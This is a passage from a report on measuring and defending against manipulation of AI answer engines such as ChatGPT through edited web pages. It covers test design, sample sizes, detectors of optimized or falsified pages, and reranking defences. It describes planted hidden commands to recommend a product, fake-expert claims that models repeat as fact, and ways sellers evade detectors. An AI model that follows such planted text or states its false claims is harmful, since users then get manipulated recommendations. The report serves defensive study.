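The field tests were easy to interpret because they used invented products, and only the planted page could explain an answer that described one. Real products are harder to test because ChatGPT may recommend a product whatever its maker writes, and ChatGPT's answers vary from run to run. Suppose a consumer group wants to know whether the maker of a blood-pressure monitor could sway ChatGPT by editing the product page. The group must compare many answers with and without the edit.

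### Choose the outcome

The group could count how often the search returns the maker's page (retrieval), how often the answer links to it (citation), how often the answer advises buying the monitor (recommendation), or how often the answer states a false claim from the page as fact (false belief). An edit can succeed on one measure and fail on another. Perplexity, for instance, cited Liu and colleagues' planted posts without repeating their details. The setup depends on the measure, because a group that gives ChatGPT the page's address can't test retrieval.

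The group should choose its main outcome before it sees any results. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) had a GPT-5.4 agent search the web and answer everyday questions. They then froze the search results, replaced one page's text with either a prose version or a version with headings and lists, and had the model write the answer again. Their declared main outcome was whether the answer cited the page at all. The structured version raised the citation rate by 4.5 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from −1.4 to 10.4, so the result was inconclusive. The number of citations the page received rose by 0.50 per answer (0.20 to 0.84), which remained significant after correction for 16 secondary tests.

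Without the declaration, the researchers could have presented the second result as the one they were looking for. A tester who checks 16 independent outcomes at the usual 5% level has a 56% chance of finding at least one that looks significant, even if the edit has no effect.

### Fix the edits the maker may make

"Editing the page" could mean anything from changing one word to inventing a clinical trial. *Humanity's Last Choice* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes describing each edit by its layer (the part of the source it changes), its action (what it does there) and its signal (the cue it is meant to affect). The table applies this scheme to the monitor page.

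| Layer | Example | Action | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface form | Make a plain sentence sound more enthusiastic | Rephrase | Persuasion |
| Information content | Replace "accurate" with "more accurate than Brand X" | Substitute | Comparative framing |
| Information content | Add the question buyers usually ask | Insert | Query matching |
| Document structure | Move the accuracy result to the top | Reorder | Salience and extractability |
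| Attribution and source signals | Link the accuracy claim to the study | Insert | Evidence support |
| Model-facing content | Add a hidden command to recommend the monitor | Insert | Model control |
| Multimodal representation | Use a photo that shows a certification badge | Substitute | Authority and credibility |

The other three actions are deleting text, compressing it, and restructuring it by changing how it is grouped. The signal records the edit's aim, whether or not the edit works. Some edits, such as the gibberish strings that Kumar and Lakkaraju's algorithm produced, have no identifiable aim, so Wen and colleagues would mark the signal as unspecified. They haven't yet tested whether people working independently label the same edits the same way.

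The permitted edits matter most when the group compares methods. Suppose one method may rewrite the whole page and raises the recommendation rate from 20% to 40%, while another may add only one sentence and reaches 30%. Some or all of the first method's lead may come from being allowed to change more, since it could have added the same sentence and rewritten the rest as well. A fair comparison would limit both methods to one sentence or let both rewrite the page. It would also give them the same budget and the same feedback from the engine, which CORE's competitors didn't have in Kong and colleagues' test.

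The one-sentence result may worry defenders more, because a stranger can add a sentence to a forum thread but can't rewrite the maker's page.

The group also needs a rule for scoring attempts that break the editing rules. If a method breaks them in 40 of 100 attempts and succeeds in half of the other 60, its success rate is 50% among valid edits but 30% overall. Wen and colleagues recommend reporting both figures and choosing the scoring rule in advance.

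### Build the versions and randomize their order

The group needs the original page, the edited page and a placebo page with an equally long edit that shouldn't matter. If the maker's edit adds 60 words about accuracy, the placebo could add 60 words about the packaging. Suppose ChatGPT recommends the monitor in 20% of answers with the original, 24% with the placebo and 30% with the edit. The accuracy text then accounts for about 6 points of the 10-point rise, and any added text would have produced the rest.

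Selvam and Ghosh instead rewrote both versions from the same facts, so neither had the advantage of being freshly polished, and kept their lengths within 25% of each other. The versions still differed in wording as well as layout. To isolate layout, the researchers also turned the prose version into a list by putting each sentence on its own line without changing the words. This raised the chance of citation by 6.7 points across all 113 pages, but lowered it by an average of 5 points in a subset that they ran twice, so list layout alone doesn't reliably explain the result.

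If the group supplies the competing pages, it should shuffle them for each question and use the same order for all three versions. Ordinary search results are a poor guide to the effect of order. In Selvam and Ghosh's data, the agent cited 85% of the pages that first appeared at rank 1 and 43% of those at rank 5. Moving the same page above a matched rival raised its chance of citation by only 7.9 percentage points, and had no effect in a second set of 56 pairs. Better pages tend to rank higher, which probably explains much of the gap between ranks 1 and 5.

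The group should also alternate the original and edited versions within each session. Kong and colleagues found that, with equal prices, Gemini ranked CORE's product first for 82.5% of brands when the addresses were in random order. The rate was 24% when CORE's product was always listed last and 29% when it was always listed first. Order is unlikely to explain the difference, since the rate was low in both positions, so something else may have changed between the batches. A group that tested the original on Monday and the edit on Tuesday could mistake such a change for an effect of the edit.

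If the group published the three versions together on the live web, they would compete with one another. The group can avoid this by using many similar products and randomly assigning their pages to get the edit, the placebo or no change.

### Repeat the runs, paraphrases and dates

Suppose ChatGPT names the maker's monitor first in 30% of its answers and the maker changes nothing. If the maker takes one screenshot in May and one in June, there is a 21% chance (0.7 × 0.3) that the monitor will appear to have risen to first place. If the maker takes ten screenshots in June and keeps the best one, that chance is 68%.

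Real answers are about this unstable. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) sent each of 200 prompts 50 times to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity from each of two countries, collecting 60,000 answers. Two answers to the same prompt on the same engine named different first items 32% of the time.

The sources that engines cite also vary. Schulte and colleagues put 32 questions to four engines over about 45 days. The sources cited on consecutive days had an average Jaccard index of 0.34 to 0.42, depending on the market. At an index of 0.35, two equally long lists share about half their sources, so Schulte and colleagues overstate the turnover when they say that about 65% of sources change from one day to the next. Runs within 24 hours of each other overlapped about as little, at 0.32 to 0.43, so most of the variation is present even without time for the web or the engine to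 change.

Schulte and colleagues recommend at least seven runs per prompt to track brands and eight to track sources. For a brand, they put the standard error (the typical error of the estimated mention rate) at about 6 percentage points after eight runs. But they calculated this by repeatedly drawing eight runs from the same ten, and such samples can't differ much. They acknowledge that the figure is a lower bound. Their standard error for a single run is 37 points, which implies about 13 points for eight independent runs (37/√8). Getting below 10 points would take about 14 runs.

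The right number of runs also depends on how close the result is. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that eight runs almost always identified the top item when it came first at least 40 percentage points more often than any other. When the top two were within 10 points, eight runs identified the right one 51% of the time, and 25 runs did so only 60% of the time. When the result is that close, the group should report how often each monitor comes first instead of declaring a winner.

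Martinez recommends asking each question in three to five paraphrases and on several dates. The questions should come from real users if possible, because Busch-Geertsema and colleagues got more stable answers to prompts written by researchers than to prompts from real users. The group should also report each engine's results separately. ChatGPT and Gemini named Kambala first every time they were asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, while Perplexity never listed it.

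### Keep answers without a search or citations

ChatGPT apparently didn't search in 57.8% of Schulte and colleagues' repeated runs in March 2026. By July, it was searching in most of Busch-Geertsema and colleagues' runs, though with different prompts. A tester could mistake such a difference in how often ChatGPT searches for the effect of an edit.

Suppose that in March, 42 of 100 answers have citations and 10 cite the maker. In July, after the edit, 90 of 100 have citations and 21 cite the maker. The maker's share of all answers rose from 10% to 21%, but its share of answers with citations stayed between 23% and 24%. The edit had no effect, and the rise came from ChatGPT citing sources more often. The group should still report both figures, because the second alone would hide that most answers in March had no citations. The total should also include refusals and questions back to the user,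 since real users would get them too.

### Calculate how many prompts the test needs

Suppose the group wants to detect a rise in the recommendation rate from 20% to 30%. If every run were independent, the number of runs needed for each version would be:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)² = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 290

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The value 1.96 sets a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size.

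Runs of the same prompt aren't independent, though. If ChatGPT recommends the monitor once in reply to a certain question, it will probably do so again. The design effect shows how many times more runs the test needs as a result:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of runs per prompt, and ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same prompt. With 8 runs per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.5 = 4.5. Each version then needs 290 × 4.5 = 1,305 runs, or about 163 prompts.

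| Runs per prompt | Design effect | Prompts per version | Total runs per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 290 | 290 |
| 3 | 2 | 193 | 580 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 163 | 1,305 |
| 25 | 13 | 151 | 3,770 |

Repeating the same prompts soon stops helping, and the test would need at least 145 prompts however many times each was run. Paraphrases of one question are likely to get similar answers, so the group shouldn't count them as separate prompts.

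These figures assume that each version gets its own prompts. The group would need far fewer prompts if it used the same ones for every version, because differences between prompts would cancel out. By my calculation, about 20 prompts with 8 runs per version would be enough if the edit raised the rate by the same 10 points on every prompt. If its effect varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 20 points, the group would need about 50 prompts.

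The correlation of 0.5 is a plausible assumption, but a small pilot should replace it with a measured value. When Selvam and Ghosh regenerated answers from the same frozen search results, 15% of the decisions about whether to cite a page changed. That implies a correlation between 0.5 and 0.7 if the model cited the pages 50% to 80% of the time. Live searches would add more variation and probably lower the correlation.

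Their own test was too small to reliably detect the 4.5-point effect they found. With 89 independent groups of questions, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 8.5 points. To have the same chance of detecting a 4.5-point effect, they would have needed roughly 320 groups.

Small samples also make rankings look more certain than they are. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) reports that across 200 queries about running gear on OpenAI's search, Tom's Guide received 9.5% of the citations (95% interval 5.5% to 12.5%) and Runner's World 6.0% (4.0% to 8.0%). The intervals overlap, and the gap is only about 1.7 times its standard error, just short of the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Sielinski works for IQRush, which sells such measurements.

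In *From Stochastic to Stable*, Sielinski (2026) suggests collecting data until the ranking settles and the differences between sites exceed the uncertainty, rather than fixing the number of queries in advance. This method suits routine monitoring better than testing an edit, because a group that keeps checking its results and stops as soon as the edit seems to work is more likely to mistake chance for a real effect. The group can still stop early if it decides beforehand how narrow the uncertainty interval must be and stops at that width whether or not the edit seems to work.

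### Let competitors edit too

An edit that works when only one page uses it may fail once rivals copy it, as in the tests by Puerto and colleagues. Martinez suggests repeating the test with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the competing pages edited. Testers should choose the edited pages at random and track the unedited pages too.

Suppose ChatGPT recommends exactly one of ten monitors in each answer, and each monitor starts out being recommended in 10% of answers. If the makers of five monitors edit their pages, and those monitors rise to 12% while the others fall to 8%, comparing edited with unedited pages shows a 4-point advantage. But each monitor with an edited page has gained only 2 points, all of it from the monitors whose pages weren't edited.

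### Check judgments by hand

The group will probably use a model to decide which of the thousands of answers recommend the monitor. Martinez advises choosing a judge from a different model family than the one that wrote the edits, hiding from it which version produced each answer, and having people check a sample that covers every condition.

Even random mistakes by the judge distort the result. If the judge misses 20% of real recommendations and wrongly counts 5% of the other answers as recommendations, a true rise from 20% to 30% appears as a rise from 20% to 27.5%. The measured effect is a quarter too small, and the test needs more prompts to detect it.

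Published checks vary in how much they prove. In Selvam and Ghosh's test, a model picked pairs of pages that supposedly supported the same fact. One author checked the pairs without seeing the results and confirmed 103 of 113. For Busch-Geertsema and colleagues, a model extracted lists, and two people checked 180 of them and found no errors in the first item.

Kong and colleagues report that their automatic check for unsupported numbers matched the majority of three human reviewers on all 50 descriptions. But they excluded a fourth reviewer after seeing the results. Including that person would have lowered the reviewers' agreement from 0.96 to 0.53, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, though the majority verdicts would have stayed the same. The sample was also easy, since all ten descriptions the majority flagged came from the method that tells a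 model to add statistics. The check was right on 91% of 194 cases from other datasets.

### Grade other people's claims

A reader judging a vendor's or researcher's claim can start with Martinez's five levels of evidence. The claims in the table are invented.

| Level | Kind of evidence | Claim that would qualify |
|---|---|---|
| A | Randomized field trial, or a strong comparison with traffic logs and controls | "We rewrote 100 of a shop's 200 pages, chosen at random, and visits from ChatGPT grew 20% more on those pages." |
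| B | Live engines, with repeated runs, paraphrases and dates | "Over four weeks, ChatGPT recommended our monitor in 30% of 1,300 answers to 160 questions, each in several wordings." |
| C | A live product that receives the pages or files from the tester | "We gave Gemini the addresses of ten monitor pages, and it ranked ours first in 70% of runs." |
| D | A test engine with retrieval, reranking and answer writing | "In our collection of 100,000 web pages, the edit raised citations by 5%." |
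| E | A fixed set of texts, an artificial ranker or a model as judge | "A model that read five product texts chose ours 80% of the time." |

The levels apply to individual claims, so one paper can contain claims at different levels. For example, Aggarwal and colleagues' main experiment is level E, and their test with files on Perplexity is level C.

The levels are ordered mostly by how closely a test resembles real use, not by how well it establishes a cause. The level B claim in the table describes what ChatGPT recommends but gives no evidence that an edit was responsible. A careful level E experiment can show that an edit changes a model's choice, though not that the page would ever reach the model. To find out whether a model is vulnerable at all, I would trust the level E experiment more.

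Suppose a vendor shows the maker a chart in which visits from ChatGPT rise fivefold after the vendor rewrote its pages. The chart uses real traffic, as a level A study would, but it doesn't qualify for level A because it has no unedited pages for comparison. It doesn't fit the lower levels either, because they concern answers and citations, not visits.

Martinez describes a case of this kind, a study by Watanabe and Nakayashiki of a website that had optimized some of its pages. Visits from ChatGPT to those pages rose 5.7-fold, but visits to the untouched pages also rose 3.5-fold as ChatGPT grew. Using a statistical model that allowed for this growth, Watanabe and Nakayashiki estimated that the edits had multiplied visits by 1.82, with a 95% interval from 1.31 to 2.54. A placebo test that moved the start of the edits to other dates gave a p-value of 0.16, too high to rule out chance by the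 usual standard. The maker should therefore ask the vendor how visits changed on the pages it did not edit.

A single screenshot doesn't reach level B, but it can still prove that manipulation is possible. When ChatGPT named Thomas Germain as a hot-dog champion, one answer was enough to show that his article had worked, because ChatGPT almost certainly would not have given that answer without it. A screenshot of ChatGPT recommending a real monitor is weaker evidence, because ChatGPT might have recommended that monitor anyway.

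## Detecting manipulated pages

A tester who controls a page can compare an assistant's answers before and after an edit, but the company that runs the assistant usually has only the published page and must judge from its text whether someone has manipulated it. If every word of the monitor maker's rewritten page is true, a detector meant to catch any optimization for answer engines should still flag it, but one meant to catch only optimization that carries a false claim should not.

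### Detecting any optimization

In *GEO-Flag*, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) assembled 3,200 texts to train and test detectors of optimization. For each of 400 questions about health, finance, technology and travel, they took a page last changed before October 2022, when ChatGPT didn't yet exist. AI models then produced a polished copy of the page and a new article based on a summary of it. These three texts count as unoptimized. The researchers created 2,000 optimized texts by applying eight families of optimizers to the original pages and the AI-written articles. The families include AutoGEO, preference manipulation attacks and rewriting by hand.

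They scored detectors with F1, which penalizes both false flags and misses:

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + false flags + misses)

The best existing method, a simple classifier based on word frequencies, scored 0.880 on the 962 test texts, where 1 is a perfect score. Even a detector that flagged every text would score 0.770, because 63% of the texts are optimized.

Accuracy also varied widely between groups of texts, which the overall score doesn't show. The word-frequency classifier correctly classified only 37.5% of the unoptimized AI-written articles, and the AI-text detector Pangram only 19.2%. The table shows how often detectors wrongly flagged unoptimized texts, inferred from the paper's accuracy figures and group sizes. Polished copies count as human-written.

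| Detector | F1 | Wrongly flagged, human-written | Wrongly flagged, AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 0.880 | 6.7% | 62.5% |
| Pangram | 0.876 | 4.2% | 80.8% |
| ModernBERT, ordinary training | 0.862 | 1.3% | 27.5% |
| ModernBERT, paired training | 0.944 | 0.8% | 11.7% |

Most of the optimizers use a language model, so a detector can score well by recognizing AI writing. Such a detector misses pages that people optimize by hand. When the researchers simply asked Gemini 3.5 Flash whether a text was optimized, it caught 99% of the preference manipulation attacks but only 4% of the texts that people had optimized.

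Paired training is Chu and colleagues' remedy. ModernBERT is a small language model that they trained to give each text a score z, with higher scores for optimized texts. Besides the usual penalty for wrong labels, they added one penalty for pairs of an original and its optimized version, and another for pairs of an original and its polished copy:

optimization penalty = max(0, 2 − (z_optimized − z_original))

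polishing penalty = |z_polished − z_original|

Suppose the monitor page scores −1.0, its optimized version 0.5 and its polished copy −0.4. The optimized version scores only 1.5 points above the original instead of the required 2, so it receives a penalty of 0.5. The polished copy should score the same as the original but scores 0.6 higher, so it receives a penalty of 0.6. Both versions come from the same original text, so a difference in their scores can't be due to who wrote the original.

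Paired training raised F1 from 0.862 to 0.944 and cut the gap between the false positive rates on AI-written and human-written texts from 0.263 to 0.108. The remaining gap may exist because the pairs train the model to ignore AI polishing, but not to ignore AI authorship of a whole article. Giving the polishing penalty more weight widened the gap, from 0.025 at half the weight to 0.150 at four times the weight.

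### How many pages are optimized?

In July 2026, Chu and colleagues ran this detector on pages that Google and Gemini had returned for 1,000 real queries in Grossman and colleagues' data. It flagged 898 of 10,095 pages, or 8.90%. Only a fifth of the pages gave a modification date. Among those, it flagged 7.0% of pages last modified in 2024, 12.8% in 2025 and 16.36% in 2026.

The share of flagged pages differs from the share of optimized pages because the detector makes mistakes. If θ is the true share, s the share of optimized pages that the detector catches (its sensitivity) and f its false positive rate, the flagged share is p = sθ + f(1 − θ). Solving for θ gives the standard correction, which Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, trace to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen:

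θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

In a separate test with 281 pairs of pages, the detector caught 250 of the optimized pages (s = 0.890) and wrongly flagged 3 of the others (f = 0.011). The corrected estimate is (0.089 − 0.011) / (0.890 − 0.011), which is still 8.9% because the misses and false flags happen to cancel out. The correction also made little difference in *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a survey of security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, where it moved the estimate from 26.1% to 26.5%.

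But all 281 unoptimized pages in that test were from before October 2022, so AI had written few if any of them. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. If 24% of the unoptimized pages in the survey were AI-written, the false positive rate would be 0.24 × 11.7% + 0.76 × 0.8% = 3.4%, and the corrected estimate would fall to 6.4%. The table repeats the calculation for other shares of AI-written pages.

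| AI-written share of unoptimized pages | Optimized, all pages | Optimized, pages modified in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.2% | 17.6% |
| 24% | 6.4% | 15.1% |
| 50% | 3.2% | 12.2% |
| 100% | None | 6.1% |

For all pages, 24% is probably too high because it includes pages that AI only edited, which the detector seldom flags by mistake. Visokay and colleagues also found AI text on only 11.6% of pages on the most central sites, compared with 27.5% on the least central ones. For pages modified in 2026, though, 24% may be too low.

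With a gap of 0.108, each 10-point rise in the share of pages written by AI adds about 1.1 points of false flags. If the AI-written share of newly modified pages rose by 30 points between 2024 and 2026, false flags would explain about 3 of the 9 points by which the flagged share rose. Some of the apparent spread of optimization would then be the spread of AI writing. The amount is uncertain because the 11.7% comes from 14 mistakes in 120 texts and has a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 19%.

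The human-written pages in the benchmark came from 14 sites, including Wikipedia, the BBC and Healthline, none of them a shop. In the survey, the detector flagged 11 of 54 Amazon pages, but none of 613 Wikipedia pages or 73 Healthline pages. Chu and colleagues suggest this is because sellers have stronger reasons to optimize. But the detector may also mistake ordinary sales copy for optimization, since its training data included no unoptimized product pages. Running it on Amazon listings archived before 2022 would help to show whether it does. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that correcting a prevalence estimate for detection errors goes wrong when error rates in the field differ from those in the validation sample.

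The detector's sensitivity is just as uncertain, because real publishers may edit more lightly than the benchmark's optimizers. With ordinary training, ModernBERT caught only 35% of AutoGEO's lightest rewrites. If the detector catches just half of the optimized pages on the real web, the 6.4% in the table becomes 11.7%. The survey therefore better supports a rough estimate of around a tenth, or a little less, than the precise figure of 8.90%.

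A weaker detector would make the estimate even worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small. For Pangram on AI-written pages, the denominator is at most 0.19, so a one-percentage-point error in its false positive rate can shift the estimate by about five percentage points.

### What one flag is worth

An operator that acts on individual pages needs to know how many of the flags are right. That depends on the base rate, the share of pages that are optimized. The table assumes 10,000 pages, a detector sensitivity of 89%, and unoptimized pages that are either all human-written (with a false positive rate of 1.1%) or all AI-written (11.7%).

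| Optimized pages | Caught | False flags, human-written | Flags that are right | False flags, AI-written | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 445 | 101 | 81% | 1,108 | 29% |
| 100 | 89 | 106 | 46% | 1,155 | 7% |

On the benchmark, 97% of the flags were correct, but only because most of the texts were optimized. A small manufacturer that has ChatGPT write an honest product page is about 14 times as likely to be falsely flagged as one that writes the page itself. Martinez also notes that a strict filter against promotion may penalize small publishers who legitimately describe their products. Chu and colleagues advise against using their detector to block pages automatically.

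The researchers also had a model rate the sources that the flagged pages cite, and 69% of 6,663 citations led to sources with little accountability or to pages that readers couldn't easily inspect. They didn't rate the citations on unflagged pages, so this doesn't show that optimized pages cite worse sources than other pages.

### Detecting false claims

Zheng, Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Counter-GEO-Bench*, tested defences against pages that combine optimization with false information. They started from 1,000 questions, each with five Google results. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote one result twice, once preserving its information and once distorting it. The distorted version repeated a false claim in at least three places and backed it with evidence such as fake experts, studies or reviews. An automatic quality check removed three quarters of the pairs, and human reviewers removed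 three more pairs, leaving 247 questions.

Three open models (Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Llama 4 Scout) then answered each question from passages of the five pages. A judge model gave an answer 1 point if it stated the false claim as fact, half a point if it hedged the claim or also gave the truth, and 0 otherwise. The attack success rate is the average of these points, and it was 55.7% without a defence. About 32% of the answers stated the false claim as fact, and another 47% got half a point.

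| Defence | Attack success rate | False claim stated outright | Clean passages blocked | Honestly optimized passages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7% | 32% | – | – |
| Granite Guardian (IBM) | 54.0% | 35% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 52.5% | 29% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| C-GEO Guard | 29.2% | 15% | 2.3% | 2.2% |

Granite Guardian and Llama Guard screen for harmful content such as threats or dangerous instructions, and a calm paragraph with a wrong number contains none. Llama Guard's 3.2-point reduction is the largest the paper reports for a general guardrail.

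NVIDIA's NeMo Self-Check asks the model whether its answer agrees with the passages it read. An answer that repeats a planted claim does agree with them. NeMo lowered the attacks' success rate by about 5 points on Gemma and Qwen, more than the paper's stated maximum for general guardrails, but at least partly by refusing to answer. It refused 6.8% of the attacked questions and 6.4% of the clean ones with Gemma, and nearly all questions with Llama 4.

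With Llama 4, 74 answers got worse and 57 got better when Granite Guardian was used. Zheng and colleagues suggest that Granite removed honest passages that contradicted the lie. But it blocked only about 17 passages across all 247 attacked questions, so most of the 131 changes must come from variation between runs. That variation is also a reason to treat Llama Guard's 3.2 points with caution.

### How the dedicated detector works

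Zheng and colleagues built a detector called C-GEO Guard, which has 184 million parameters, about 2% as many as Granite Guardian or Llama Guard. It converts each passage into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Training made the embeddings of distorted passages more similar to one another and less similar to those of honest rewrites and untouched text. The training data came from the 750 questions left out of the benchmark.

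Zheng and colleagues then grouped the distorted training passages into eight classes by the trick they use, such as fake authority or fake citations. They averaged the embeddings in each class k and scaled the average to length 1, which gives a class average c_k. A new passage with embedding e, also of length 1, gets the score

score(e) = max over k of (e · c_k)

The product e · c_k is the cosine of the angle between the passage and the class average. The detector blocks any passage that scores at least 0.90, meaning one within about 26 degrees of some class average. It would block a passage 20 degrees from the fake-citation average, which scores 0.94, but not one at 30 degrees, which scores 0.87.

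On held-out training material, a threshold of 0.90 caught 65% of the distorted passages and blocked 2.6% of the clean ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.84 would catch 90% of the distorted passages but block 10.7% of the clean ones.

C-GEO Guard blocked honestly optimized passages no more often than clean ones, so the monitor maker's truthful rewrite would probably not be blocked more often for being optimized. Answers to questions without an attack stayed as accurate as before. But an answer draws on about 11 passages. At a false positive rate of 2.3%, roughly one ordinary answer in four would lose at least one of them, if the errors are independent. The benchmark also includes a false page for every question. If only 1 in 1,000 passages on the real web were distorted, fewer than 3% of the passages the detector blocked would be distorted ones.

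C-GEO Guard recognizes the style of lies backed by fake experts and fake studies, but it doesn't check facts. If the maker changed "within 3 mmHg" to "within 1 mmHg" and left the rest of the page alone, the embedding would hardly change. The training even included about 18 false rewrites that were almost identical to their originals, as examples of text to let through.

Its results with other attack texts are consistent with this. When GPT-5.5 wrote the attacks from the same instructions, the detector cut the success rate from 55.7% to 22.1%, although honest rewrites then led to less accurate answers (82.6% instead of 86.8%). With independently written instructions, which didn't require the attacker to repeat the claim three times, the detector cut the success rate only from 50.6% to 34.4%.

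### Filters for gibberish, sales talk and persuasion

Older filters look for simpler signs. A perplexity filter flags surprising text, such as Kumar and Lakkaraju's gibberish strings, and a keyword filter flags promotional phrases such as "top choice". *GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the later of the two benchmarks with that name, compared both filters with an AI judge that decides whether a listing contains text meant to influence a ranking. It used 15 manipulation methods on 729 items.

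Perplexity identified only the strings that an algorithm had optimized on the model's weights. The fluent attacks and rewrites were more predictable than the original listings, so a perplexity filter would let them through. For the other two filters, the table shows the average number of places an item gains, scaled to a list of ten, when the operator replaces every flagged text with the original. Each filter wrongly flags about 6% of untouched listings, and the two together flag 10%.

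| Method | No filter | AI judge | Keyword filter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text revised with the ranker's feedback, written by Llama | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| The same, written by Qwen | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| All rewriting styles combined | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Statistics added | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| More authoritative | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| String optimized on the model's weights | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

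The two filters catch different things, so combining them helps, but the authoritative rewrite still keeps more than half of its gain. A threshold that works in one shop may fail in another. When Nimase and colleagues set the judge to flag 5% of the original listings in four collections, it flagged 43% of the originals in the fifth.

*SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) looks for persuasion instead. A language model scores each listing from 0 to 1 on each of five devices: appeals to authority, appeals to popularity, urgency, attacks on competitors, and step-by-step arguments that end in "choose this". In practice, the system flags a listing if any score reaches 0.8 and moves it to the bottom of the ranking. It caught 90% of CORE's step-by-step arguments and 96% of its invented reviews, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 5,754 honest texts. A perplexity filter caught at most 5% of the same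 attacks.

Because CORE's texts are very long, a filter that flagged listings of more than 3,437 characters did almost as well, catching 87% of the arguments and 80% of the reviews with 1.1% false flags. SCI-Defense kept working when attacks and honest texts were of equal length, so it measures more than length. But the attacks, the ranking and the scoring all used GPT-4o mini, which may make the attacks easier to recognize. One affiliation on the paper is TopCited.ai, a company that already uses the system.

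SCI-Defense caught invented quotations 70% of the time but added statistics only 3% of the time, although it was expected to detect both. Nimase and colleagues' judge flagged 74% of the texts with added statistics. Their judge looked for attempts to influence a ranking, while SCI-Defense's looked for the five devices, and a made-up number may look like such an attempt without using any of those devices. Nimase and colleagues also accepted about five times as many false flags as SCI-Defense.

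### When attackers adapt

In all of these tests, the attackers wrote their texts without access to the detector. Even without that access, mild evasion helped them. When Chu and colleagues told the optimizers to avoid formulaic structure and obvious signs of optimization, ModernBERT with ordinary training caught 85% of the texts written with Aggarwal and colleagues' strategies, down from 94%, and 82% of those written with AutoGEO, down from 92%. Texts optimized by hand were harder to detect. When the detector also had to name the method, it recognized 33% of them after ordinary training and 76% after paired training.

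Evading detection can also weaken an attack. Yu and colleagues shortened CORE's texts until the listings were no longer than honest ones, and the length filter then did no better than chance. The shortened attacks put their product in the top three in 17.5% to 19% of cases, compared with 51% at full length and about 7% without an attack. But 172 of the 197 shortened attacks that succeeded also got past SCI-Defense. An attacker may prefer a small, undetected gain to a large one that leads to a penalty.

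A seller who can see a detector's verdicts can keep testing drafts until one passes. If the detector catches 90% of the seller's drafts and its mistakes are independent, at least one of 20 drafts will get through 88% of the time. Real drafts resemble one another, so the true figure would be lower, but the seller can also revise each draft in response to the last verdict, as CORE does with rankings. In Bagga and colleagues' shopping experiment, optimizing manipulative instructions to avoid being reported made them more neutral in tone.

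Keeping verdicts secret would slow such a seller down, but it would also prevent honest sellers from contesting false flags. SCI-Defense records which device triggered each flag so that sellers can appeal, but a dishonest seller can use the same record to learn which sentences to tone down.

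## Reducing the influence of manipulated pages

An operator that doesn't trust a detector enough to block pages can keep every page and limit how much each one affects the answer. It can do this when reranking the candidates, when the model writes the answer, or when developers train the model. These measures don't require deciding whether a particular page is manipulated, but they still favour some pages over others and can reduce the influence of the honest monitor maker's page.

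### Reranking by source or by signs of rewriting

The simplest adjustment is to weight pages by their type of source. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) multiplies a page's similarity to the query by a fixed weight for its source type. Suppose an unknown shop has a weight of 0.5 and a medical journal 0.9. A shop page with a similarity of 0.9 then scores 0.45, and a journal article with a similarity of 0.6 scores 0.54, so the article ranks first. On 120 health documents, such weights raised precision in the top five results from 0.48 to 0.72. The test assumed that a document's metadata reveals a weak source, but a sponsored article on a respected site would get the site's high weight, and a new manufacturer with accurate data would get the same low weight as the unknown shop.

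GEO Defender analyzes the text instead. Li, Shao and colleagues designed it to counter pages rewritten to suit a model's preferences, even if the facts stay the same (*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, 2026). It has one part for reranking and one for writing the answer.

The reranking part starts from an ordinary reranker, a small open model called Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B, and leaves its weights frozen. A small add-on learns a correction to each page's score:

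correction = adjusted score − original score

The add-on trains on two kinds of pairs. In one, a page's original version should gain on its rewritten version. In the other, a different relevant page from the same search should gain on that rewritten version. For each pair, the training minimizes

preference penalty = −ln σ(0.1 × (correction of preferred page − correction of rewritten page))

where σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The penalty shrinks as the rewritten page falls further behind. But the add-on could also reduce it by pushing one untouched page far above the others, which would spoil the ranking. A further term discourages this:

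order penalty = (correction of original page − correction of other page)²

Suppose the frozen reranker gives the maker's original page 2.0, the rewritten version 3.0 and a health site's page 2.5. The add-on changes these scores to 2.1, 1.0 and 2.6. The rewritten version drops from first to last. The two untouched pages both gain 0.1, so they keep their order and the order penalty is zero. If the health site's page had gained 1.5 instead, the penalty would be (0.1 − 1.5)² = 1.96.

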